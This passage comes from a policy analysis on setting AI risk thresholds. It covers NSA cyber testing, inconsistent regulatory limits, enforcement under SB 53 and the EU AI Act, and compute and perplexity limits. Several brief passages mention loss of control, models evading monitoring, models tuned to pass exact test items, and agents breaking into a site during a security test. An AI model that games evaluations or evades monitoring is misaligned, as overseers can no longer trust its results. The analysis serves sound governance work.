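President Trump replaced this arrangement in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum and mainly covers how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its public text doesn't divide testing by domain, though it calls for a classified annex within 90 days.

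Much of the division remains in practice. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and is the same center that assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI. *Careers at CAISSI*, a page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a cyber team, a chemical and biological team, and a Frontier Assessment team that studies general capabilities. CAISSI also chairs a taskforce that more than 10 agencies had joined by May 2026 to pool their expertise and assess risks together, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

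Britain's AISI has a similar structure. Its 2025 research agenda has separate strands for cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and AI's influence on people. Other teams study safeguards and evaluation methods that apply to all of these areas. The criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing.

In both countries, specialists mostly design and run tests. The clearest case of specialists also setting a limit is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to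 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers no other domain and rules out compulsory licensing.

### What secrecy justifies

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test secret. Published questions could reveal which software weaknesses the agency knows about, and developers could train their models on the questions. Only people with security clearance can write such a test, and a physicist cleared for nuclear secrets may have no access to cyber secrets. This supports testing each domain separately.

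The limit itself could be public even if the test questions stay secret. For example, the NSA could announce that it sets its threshold where it expects a model to add $5 billion a year in damage, and officials responsible for biology could compare their own threshold with it. Sometimes even a summary might help an enemy, for example by confirming that a model can assist with a particular weapon. In those cases, a small group of cleared officials could still compare the results from every domain, as was meant to happen for the President's annual report under the 2024 memorandum.

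The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not release the document or the measures it would use, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cyber threshold is stricter or looser than the biological thresholds companies set for themselves.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standard. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. If a second group can safely see the NSA's evidence, the standard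 can be reviewed despite the secrecy, as long as the reviewers are chosen carefully.

Specialist agencies may also have interests of their own. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, so a model that is good at breaking into computers could be useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency has a key role in the testing program, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nothing suggests that this interest has distorted the threshold, but any distortion would be hard to notice if one agency set the limit and kept it secret.

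### What specialists know, and what they don't

Designing a test requires domain knowledge. In the biology trial described earlier, someone without laboratory training would have missed the unworkable plans in participants' notebooks. Chemistry also has its own specialized test. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risk of models used in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

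Even within one domain, estimating harm requires several kinds of expertise. For a biological attack, a virologist can judge how much a model helps with the laboratory work. An intelligence analyst has a better idea of how many groups would try. An epidemiologist can estimate how far the disease would spread, and a hospital planner how many patients would survive. A threat model needs all of these estimates, and "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive.

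One way to combine these contributions is to split the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a company could ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, instead of asking everyone about the whole attack. Each assessor would then judge the stage they know best, and it would be harder for anyone to steer the answer. The virologist would still have no special authority over the final figure, because specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament did only about as well as skilled generalists.

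Deciding how much harm to tolerate is a different kind of task. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model would add a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, but would also speed up the development of several medicines. A virologist can't learn from virology whether the medicines are worth the added risk. The answer depends on how much people value the medicines, how they feel about the danger and who would bear it. Koessler and her co-authors call regulators the most legitimate actors to make such choices, and the British parliamentary committee mentioned earlier reached a similar conclusion about government.

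Specialists can reply that the tasks aren't really separable. Whoever decides that a biological trigger fires at a score of 80 percent rather than 60 has already decided how much danger to allow. That is true when the specialists deliver only a passing score. They could instead deliver a range of possible triggers with the risk they associate with each, as in this invented example:

| Score on the domain's test | Yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people: biology | The same, for cyberattack |
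|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If officials will accept a chance of one in 100,000 in each domain, the biological trigger should be set at 60 percent and the cyber trigger at 40 percent. If the two groups of specialists had each chosen a passing score of 80 percent, the triggers would have looked equally strict, but the cyber trigger would have allowed five times as much risk as the biological one. The entries in a real table would be wide ranges, and those for loss of control might be too wide to use. But without such a table, only the specialists who set a passing score can see the guess behind it.

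### What AI experts say about who should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) included this question in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly members of an OECD network of AI policy experts along with AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Respondents scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and five of the statements concerned who should set thresholds.

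| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents did not trust companies to set thresholds alone. They agreed strongly (+1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They wanted advice from academic and research institutions most (+1.43) and from the general public least (+0.66), though they still leaned toward including the public. These answers fit a process in which experts advise and a broader group decides.

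The survey's five options didn't include a committee of virologists or security engineers, so it doesn't show how respondents would have rated domain specialists. The respondents also weren't chosen for their knowledge of pathogens or networks. Their preference for mixed panels is evidence of what people who work on AI consider legitimate, not of which body would set better limits.

Respondents also agreed that different harms should have different risk thresholds (+1.22) and disagreed with having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), but someone could give both answers and still want one limit on deaths from all domains together. The examples of different harms were deaths and economic damage, which are measured in different units, whereas a biological attack and a cyberattack can both cause deaths. Some people may also have rejected the single threshold because they wanted a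 second, lower one for risks that need no further action.

### What inconsistent limits have cost elsewhere

When separate groups set limits without comparing them, the limits can differ widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a review of safety rules in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

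Differences in scope may explain part of this 100,000-fold gap, because a limit for one tunnel has to be stricter than a limit for all of a country's tunnels. If the Swiss figure applied to each of 1,000 similar sites, their combined limit would be one in 100 million, which is still 100 times stricter than the British figure. Limits on the risk to any one person vary much less. Many regulators in separate fields use one in a million per year, apparently because they copied one another.

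The best-known evidence on the harm from inconsistency comes from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which collected published economic analyses of 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. Tengs and colleagues adjusted the published estimates to a common set of definitions, then divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it would save. The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

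| Kind of measure, or agency | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7.6 million |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 58 years through injury prevention. The medians for the aviation and environmental agencies differ by a factor of about 330. Each agency had its own specialists, and apparently none was responsible for comparing its measures with the others'.

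In a 1996 study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated how many lives are lost because of such differences. According to the NCPA, a US think tank, their team at Harvard gathered the yearly cost and effectiveness of 185 measures, using experts' estimates where the literature had gaps. One measure, controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade. Tengs and Graham calculated that the United States spent $21.4 billion a year on the 185 measures and prevented about 56,700 deaths, and that spending the same sum on the most cost-effective of them would have prevented about 60,200 more.

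The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman criticized these studies in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (2002). They pointed out that most of the environmental measures in the 1996 study had never taken effect. Canceling those measures would free no money, so environmental regulation could not have caused most of the loss. The medians in the 1995 study have the same problem because they include measures that analysts had only proposed. If an agency considered an expensive measure and sensibly rejected it, the measure still raises the agency's median.

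Critics also object to how the studies value benefits. The studies count deaths but not nonfatal illness or damage to nature, though preventing these is among the main reasons for controlling pollution. The studies also discount future benefits by 5 percent a year, so a life-year saved in 20 years counts as 0.38 of one saved today. This makes measures against slow diseases such as cancer look about 2.7 times as expensive as they otherwise would. Without that effect, the median cost of toxin control would still be about 20 times that of injury prevention.

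The estimate of 60,200 lives also assumes that someone could move the money. Much of it belonged to private firms, and a factory that spends less on filters doesn't give the savings to a vaccination program. The figure is best read as the number of lives that moving the money could have saved, not as a death toll from bad regulation. The wide variation in cost is better supported than the lives lost, and it was known before the 1990s. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy analyses and found that the single values analysts placed on a life ranged from $55,000 to $7 million.

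The comparison with AI has a further limit, because these studies measure how much people pay to reduce risk, while a trigger determines how much risk remains. Spending consistently per life saved can leave different levels of risk in each domain. Suppose $10 million spent on screening biological questions prevents 10 expected deaths, and the same sum spent on cyber safeguards prevents one. A regulator trying to save the most lives would spend on biology until another $10 million saved no more lives there than in cyber, and by then the remaining biological risk might be far below the cyber risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that equal limits lead to a consistent allocation of safety resources, but that holds only if reducing risk costs about the same in each domain.

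### Why separate judgments drift apart

Even careful specialists can set limits that diverge. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov, argues that people judge a case mainly against others of the same kind. A person who hears about a polluted river compares it with other environmental problems and may never compare it with a workplace injury.

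Kahneman later described one such experiment in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Participants acting as jurors decided how much a company should pay as punishment. In one case, a child suffered burns because a manufacturer had not made pajamas fire-resistant enough. In the other, a bank's dishonest dealings cost another bank $10 million. Half of the participants judged the child's case first and half judged the bank's, and in these first judgments they awarded the defrauded bank more than the child. Once participants saw both cases, they raised the child's award above the bank's.

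The researchers found the same reversal with donations. People who saw only one appeal offered more to protect dolphins than to pay for skin-cancer checks for farmworkers, but people who saw both offered more for the farmworkers. Dolphins rank high among environmental causes, while skin checks rank low among public health causes. Seeing both appeals made people notice that one was about human beings.

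The researchers pointed to a similar pattern in US law. At the time, the maximum fine was $7,000 for a serious violation of worker safety rules and $25,000 for a violation of the Wild Bird Conservation Act. Each amount may have seemed reasonable beside other penalties from the same agency. The mismatch appears only when the two are compared, and no one was responsible for comparing them.

AI triggers that use words such as "severe" or "significant" can have the same problem. A biosecurity expert may reserve "severe" for a pandemic, while a cybersecurity expert may use it for a week-long power outage. Both could use the word consistently for years without discovering that one of them meant something 1,000 times larger than the other did.

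The experiments involved ordinary people awarding money, so they don't show how large the effect would be among specialists working from risk estimates. Comparison can also mislead, because, as Sunstein later noted, people who judge two options together may give too much weight to the difference that is easiest to see. The evidence supports having someone compare the domains before setting limits, without assuming that the first reaction to the comparison is correct.

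### When a difference in strictness is justified

Unequal limits are sometimes right. People may reasonably want more protection from harms that are terrifying, irreversible, imposed without the victims' consent, or borne by vulnerable people. Regulators already act on some of these reasons. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

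Some of these reasons don't distinguish one AI domain from another. Consent can't explain a much stricter limit for one domain than for another, because the victims of an engineered pandemic, a blackout caused by hackers or a runaway AI system would mostly not have agreed to the risk. Consent clearly matters elsewhere. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as great as those imposed on them. Vulnerability varies more within domains than between them. A cyberattack on a hospital harms sicker people than one on a bank, which may justify special protection for hospitals but not a different limit for the whole cyber domain.

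Dread differs between domains, but whether it justifies different limits is disputed. In research that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first among 30 risky activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. One argument for counting dread is that fear is itself a harm, and a frightening attack causes panic and lasting disruption. The objection is that if regulators follow fear, more people will die from causes that attract less attention. A regulator could reasonably include the expected panic when it estimates severity, as long as it does this for every domain and doesn't also tighten the limit for the same reason.

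Irreversibility is a stronger reason for limits to differ. A company can rebuild its computers after an attack, but nobody can recover from human extinction, and a society that has permanently lost control of its AI systems can't correct the mistake. This supports stricter limits for engineered pandemics and the worst forms of loss of control than for ransomware. The argument applies to particular outcomes rather than entire domains, since many failures of control would be minor and easy to fix.

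Officials who set a stricter limit in one domain than in another should state the reason and how much weight it carries, then apply that weight wherever the reason holds. Suppose they decide in advance that a death in an irreversible catastrophe counts 10 times as much as any other. If the limit for ordinary cyberattacks is 100 expected deaths a year, the limit for irreversible loss of control should be 10. If the actual limit is one, it is 100 times stricter than the cyberattack limit, and officials need another reason for the remaining factor of 10. If they consider an engineered pandemic just as irreversible but allow 100 expected deaths a year from it, they are applying the weight inconsistently.

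Officials should set the weights before seeing which limits they produce, because someone free to choose the weights afterward can explain almost any gap between limits. They should then check the weights against a domain they didn't have in mind when setting them. They could also bring the specialists together and show each group how much risk the others' triggers seem to allow. If biologists and security engineers both still defend a gap after that comparison, it is much less likely to be an accident.

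This procedure needs at least rough estimates of risk. If the biological trigger might allow from 0.1 to 100 expected deaths a year and the cyber trigger from 1 to 10, nobody can tell which is stricter. The specialists can still record how much risk they believe their trigger allows and why, so officials can compare the limits once better evidence narrows the ranges.

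## Are separate triggers easier for regulators to check and enforce?

Regulators can check and enforce a separate trigger more easily than a limit on total risk. Before a model exists, they can write down a condition such as "the model completes a simulated attack on a company network" and specify the safeguard required if the model meets it. An outside tester can then check whether it does. If the company releases the model without the required safeguard, a lawyer can cite the condition in court. An estimate of total risk is much harder to rely on in court, because the company can dispute every assumption in it.

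The Frontier Model Forum adds that safeguards against biological and cyber misuse can take a long time to prepare, so developers need to know in advance what will require them. It also argues that without preset limits, companies make safety decisions case by case. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that nine of 12 company policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

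### How an estimate can shrink

The cyber estimate described earlier depends heavily on its assumptions. Three debatable changes to those assumptions lowered the same model's estimated added harm from $67.9 billion a year to about $0.55 billion, which is below the $1 billion limit.

A company could greatly lower its overall risk estimate without lying. Suppose the estimate multiplies five uncertain numbers, such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. If the company's analysts choose a value 30 percent lower for each, the result falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of the original. A regulator who objected would have to show that at least some of the five choices were unreasonable, and there may be no data to show this for an unprecedented attack.

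A company can also lower a test score by giving the model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer instructions, but a regulator can set all of these in advance and repeat the test. A regulator could set the assumptions behind a risk estimate too, for instance by requiring every company to assume that 50 groups a year would attempt a certain attack. Companies could then no longer adjust that number, though their estimates might still be badly wrong, all in the same way.

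Some separate triggers depend on assumptions as much as an overall risk number does. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so anyone checking it has to estimate harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold mostly describes what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". That is much easier to test, although people could still disagree about which targets are reasonably hardened. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's.

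### When precision is worth its cost

Legal scholars have studied this choice in other fields. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Most of a *rule* is decided before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Much of a *standard* is decided afterward, as when a law bans driving at an excessive speed and a judge decides what speed was excessive.

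Rules take more work to write, because someone has to study the question first. Standards take more work to apply, because people have to guess how a judge would rule and judges have to work out the answer in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules are more likely to be worth the extra work when similar situations come up often.

Suppose a precise cyber trigger and its test cost $10 million to develop and $100,000 each time someone applies them. A standard forbidding "unacceptable cyber risk" costs $1 million to write, but each use requires $1 million of work by experts and lawyers. The trigger costs $9 million more at the start and saves $900,000 per use, so it pays for itself after 10 uses.

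The calculation is less favorable when rules go out of date. If models outgrow the test within a year, all 10 uses must happen in that year. That is plausible for cyber risks, since several companies release new models and versions every few months, but less so for a danger that only one or two models are close to posing.

Regulators also have a reason to prefer precise rules for AI that has little to do with cost. A standard that courts apply after harm occurs deters companies that expect to pay for the harm, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Officials could instead apply a standard before a model is released, as regulators do when they approve a new medicine, but they would then have to judge every model.

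Kaplow's distinction is separate from the choice between one domain and all of them:

| | One domain | All domains together |
|---|---|---|
| **Content mostly fixed in advance** | The model completes the 32-step simulated attack at least once in 10 attempts | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Content mostly left to judgment** | The model can "significantly help" people with basic training to make a biological weapon | The EU Code's requirement that overall systemic risk be acceptable |

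Officials can check either condition in the top row fairly easily but would struggle to check either one in the bottom row. Ease of checking and enforcement is therefore a reason to prefer measurable limits to vague ones. It is a reason to prefer separate limits only where nobody can find a good single measure that covers everything.

### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack, with Mythos Preview somewhat ahead. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold, and OpenAI applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had said that advanced cyber abilities could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without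 settling the question. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but its policy does not commit it to adding safeguards if the tests find them.

Anthropic did, however, withhold Mythos Preview from general release and give access to selected organizations, largely so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with added protections. Mythos Preview, the model without a trigger, therefore had tighter access restrictions. If vetting customers removes as much of the harm as Anterola and colleagues guessed, Anthropic's approach may well have been safer.

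The trigger did make a difference to what outsiders could demand. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without the safeguards, critics could have quoted the sentence in its policy that it had broken. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, they would have found no such sentence about cyberattack in its scaling policy. (Anthropic has a separate compliance document for California's law that does cover cyberattack, so the state might still have had something to cite.)

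Companies can also withdraw voluntary precautions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Lena allows that both decisions may have been in good faith, but argues that regulators should be doing the job now left to companies' good faith.

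### What officials can enforce

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework, doesn't follow it, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or doesn't report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, about the smallest that the law's main duties cover. The Attorney General can't use the law to replace a lax threshold with a stricter one or to order a company to withdraw a model.

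Separate triggers are easy to enforce only if they are precise, but California's law discourages companies from making precise commitments because these carry more legal risk. If a company commits to halting a release after one successful simulated attack, the state has a clear way to prove a violation, but it has almost no way to do so if the company promises only to "consider appropriate measures."

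Officials also need independent evidence that a trigger has been met. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through the AI Office. According to Martino Lena, the Office's main powers are to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and ask for corrective measures under Article 93. Those measures can include restricting or withdrawing a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company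 with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can ask for safeguards even if a model hasn't reached any of the company's triggers, as long as its own evaluation gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern about systemic risk. The law therefore lets officials act on a broad judgment, but they have to defend that judgment if the company challenges it. It is much easier to show that a model has passed a tier the company defined itself than to defend an estimate the company rejects.

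But the Office is checking companies against criteria that the companies wrote. Martino Lena describes how many choices behind a safety claim look technical but are partly value judgments. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused to do the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same model.

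She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise and require every company to explain what it decided at each. Officials could then see which companies consistently choose the less cautious option, even without a common rule about what to choose. This would probably make separate triggers easier to compare, but it would not settle how strict they should be.

### The decline of the compute threshold

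Compute thresholds should be the easiest limits to enforce, because the number of training operations is a single figure that covers every domain and that a company can calculate from its own records. But it is a rough proxy for danger, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends using it only as a first filter.

Recent disclosures suggest that the compute filter now misses many models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including training after the first stage. Many had used "considerably less", according to the disclosure as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

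Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into the site, where developers share AI models, during a security test.

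Better algorithms are the main reason fixed computing thresholds become outdated. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the figure the EU already uses. At that rate, the tenfold cut would offset only about 2.1 years of progress.

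McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible. He also wants rules to account for what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

The episode also shows that even a simple number can be hidden from outsiders. Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. An inspector with access to the records could have corrected the mistake easily, but journalists and rival companies couldn't.

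International agreements are also harder to enforce when dangerous models take less computing to train. As backslashN points out, some proposals assume governments can watch every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The less computing such a model needs, the more clusters they would have to watch.

The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission also designate a model below the 10²⁵ line if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The number remains a convenient test for most models, and officials can use their judgment on exceptions if they notice them.

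Regulators could also limit how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable, instead of counting the operations behind each model. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out what such a rule needs. Cutting the restricted work would need to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts would need to mostly agree on which work is restricted.

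The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. It would be almost impossible to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities and accept that the definition will be harder to apply. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different single measure. During pretraining, an AI model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the correct token. A model that gives the correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *pretraining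 loss*. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. He therefore wants companies to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the central passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He doesn't know what those abilities will be and warns that perhaps nobody is testing for them.

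That warning points to a weakness of domain tests, which can check for skill at hacking or virology but not for a danger that nobody has named. A limit on general ability could apply before anyone knew which domain the danger would come from. It would improve full coverage, in the sense used earlier, although it limits capability rather than risk.

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are thinking. The limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation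 of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better basis for pacing for this reason. Perplexity figures also seem to show a recent change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Lowering the loss by 0.1 would take a company about four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one.

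### Why one number may miss the danger

Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, describes them.

First, the loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results. This stage now accounts for large gains in ability. Kaplan compares OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index described earlier:

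| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would have passed, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same problem. Their losses were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

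Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but would find it harder to tell whether a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at once was evading the limit or just trying a better method.

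Even when companies report honestly, their perplexity figures can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2.4 on that word. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, provided both companies also used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily.

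Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. He adds that companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods.

Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an *overhang*. If discoveries continued at the recent pace during a one-year pause, companies could lower their loss by 0.156 as soon as it ended, as much as seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could produce an AI researcher better than any human.

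They still support the proposal, though they prefer other proposals. Perplexity is a concrete number, which makes it harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe. A pause can be worthwhile even if some progress resumes faster afterward, and companies could add limits on later training after agreeing on a first standard. These are reasonable grounds for using perplexity as one of several measures, as Pachocki himself proposed, but not for relying on it alone.

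Kaplan would also use several measures: overall ability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His list doesn't divide dangers into the usual domains, such as biology and cyberattack, so regulators can reject a single number without going back to those domains.

### When a model meets the words but not the danger

Precise triggers can stop tracking risk in the same way. Many existing models meet Anthropic's higher biological threshold if the text is read literally. The company could apply expensive safeguards that it considers unnecessary, ignore its own text or rewrite it. Rewriting may be the most sensible choice, but to an outsider it looks the same as loosening a limit because a model has reached it.

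When a company rewords a threshold, a regulator could more easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or accepting more risk if the company had to record the level of risk the original threshold represented. Suppose the original was meant to apply once a model added a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If the company shows that the new wording applies at about the same risk, it has corrected a mistake. If the new wording applies only at one in 10,000, the company is accepting 10 times as much risk. Triggers that avoid risk estimates are easy to apply, but without an estimate it is hard to tell whether a revision allows more risk.

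Literal wording can also let a dangerous model through. The Frontier Model Forum describes *outcome-based thresholds*, which name a disaster and the scenarios that could lead to it. Testers then ask whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This keeps attention on the harm, but if two companies release equally capable models at the same time, each can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario.

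The better defined a danger is, the easier it also becomes for companies and regulators to neglect other dangers. A developer could train its model to refuse the exact requests that testers use but still answer similar ones, then show the regulator perfect test results. American nuclear regulators made a related mistake before Three Mile Island, when they concentrated on large pipes.

Defenders can reply that people can at least see when a precise trigger fails. Anthropic's biological wording became a public problem because anyone could compare it with what models could do, which would have been impossible with a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The failure of the 10²⁶ threshold was also easy to describe once Anthropic released its figures, and regulators know which number to change. A mistaken estimate of total risk could go unnoticed until a catastrophe occurred, or indefinitely if none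 did.

This reply works only if someone corrects the trigger soon enough, and the company it restricts shouldn't decide when. A regulator could let companies tighten a threshold at any time but require notice before they loosen one. It could also apply the old wording to any model they had already begun to test. Anterola and colleagues suggest common minimum thresholds, measured the same way, which companies could tighten but not loosen. If such a minimum for cyberattack had applied in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have needed safeguards under the same test, whatever each company's own policy said.

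## How much total risk do separate limits allow?

Suppose a government limits the chance of an AI catastrophe to one in 10,000 a year in each of four domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets such a figure. The limits in this example apply to the risk that remains after a developer has added its safeguards. If a developer just meets all four, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as four in 10,000 a year.

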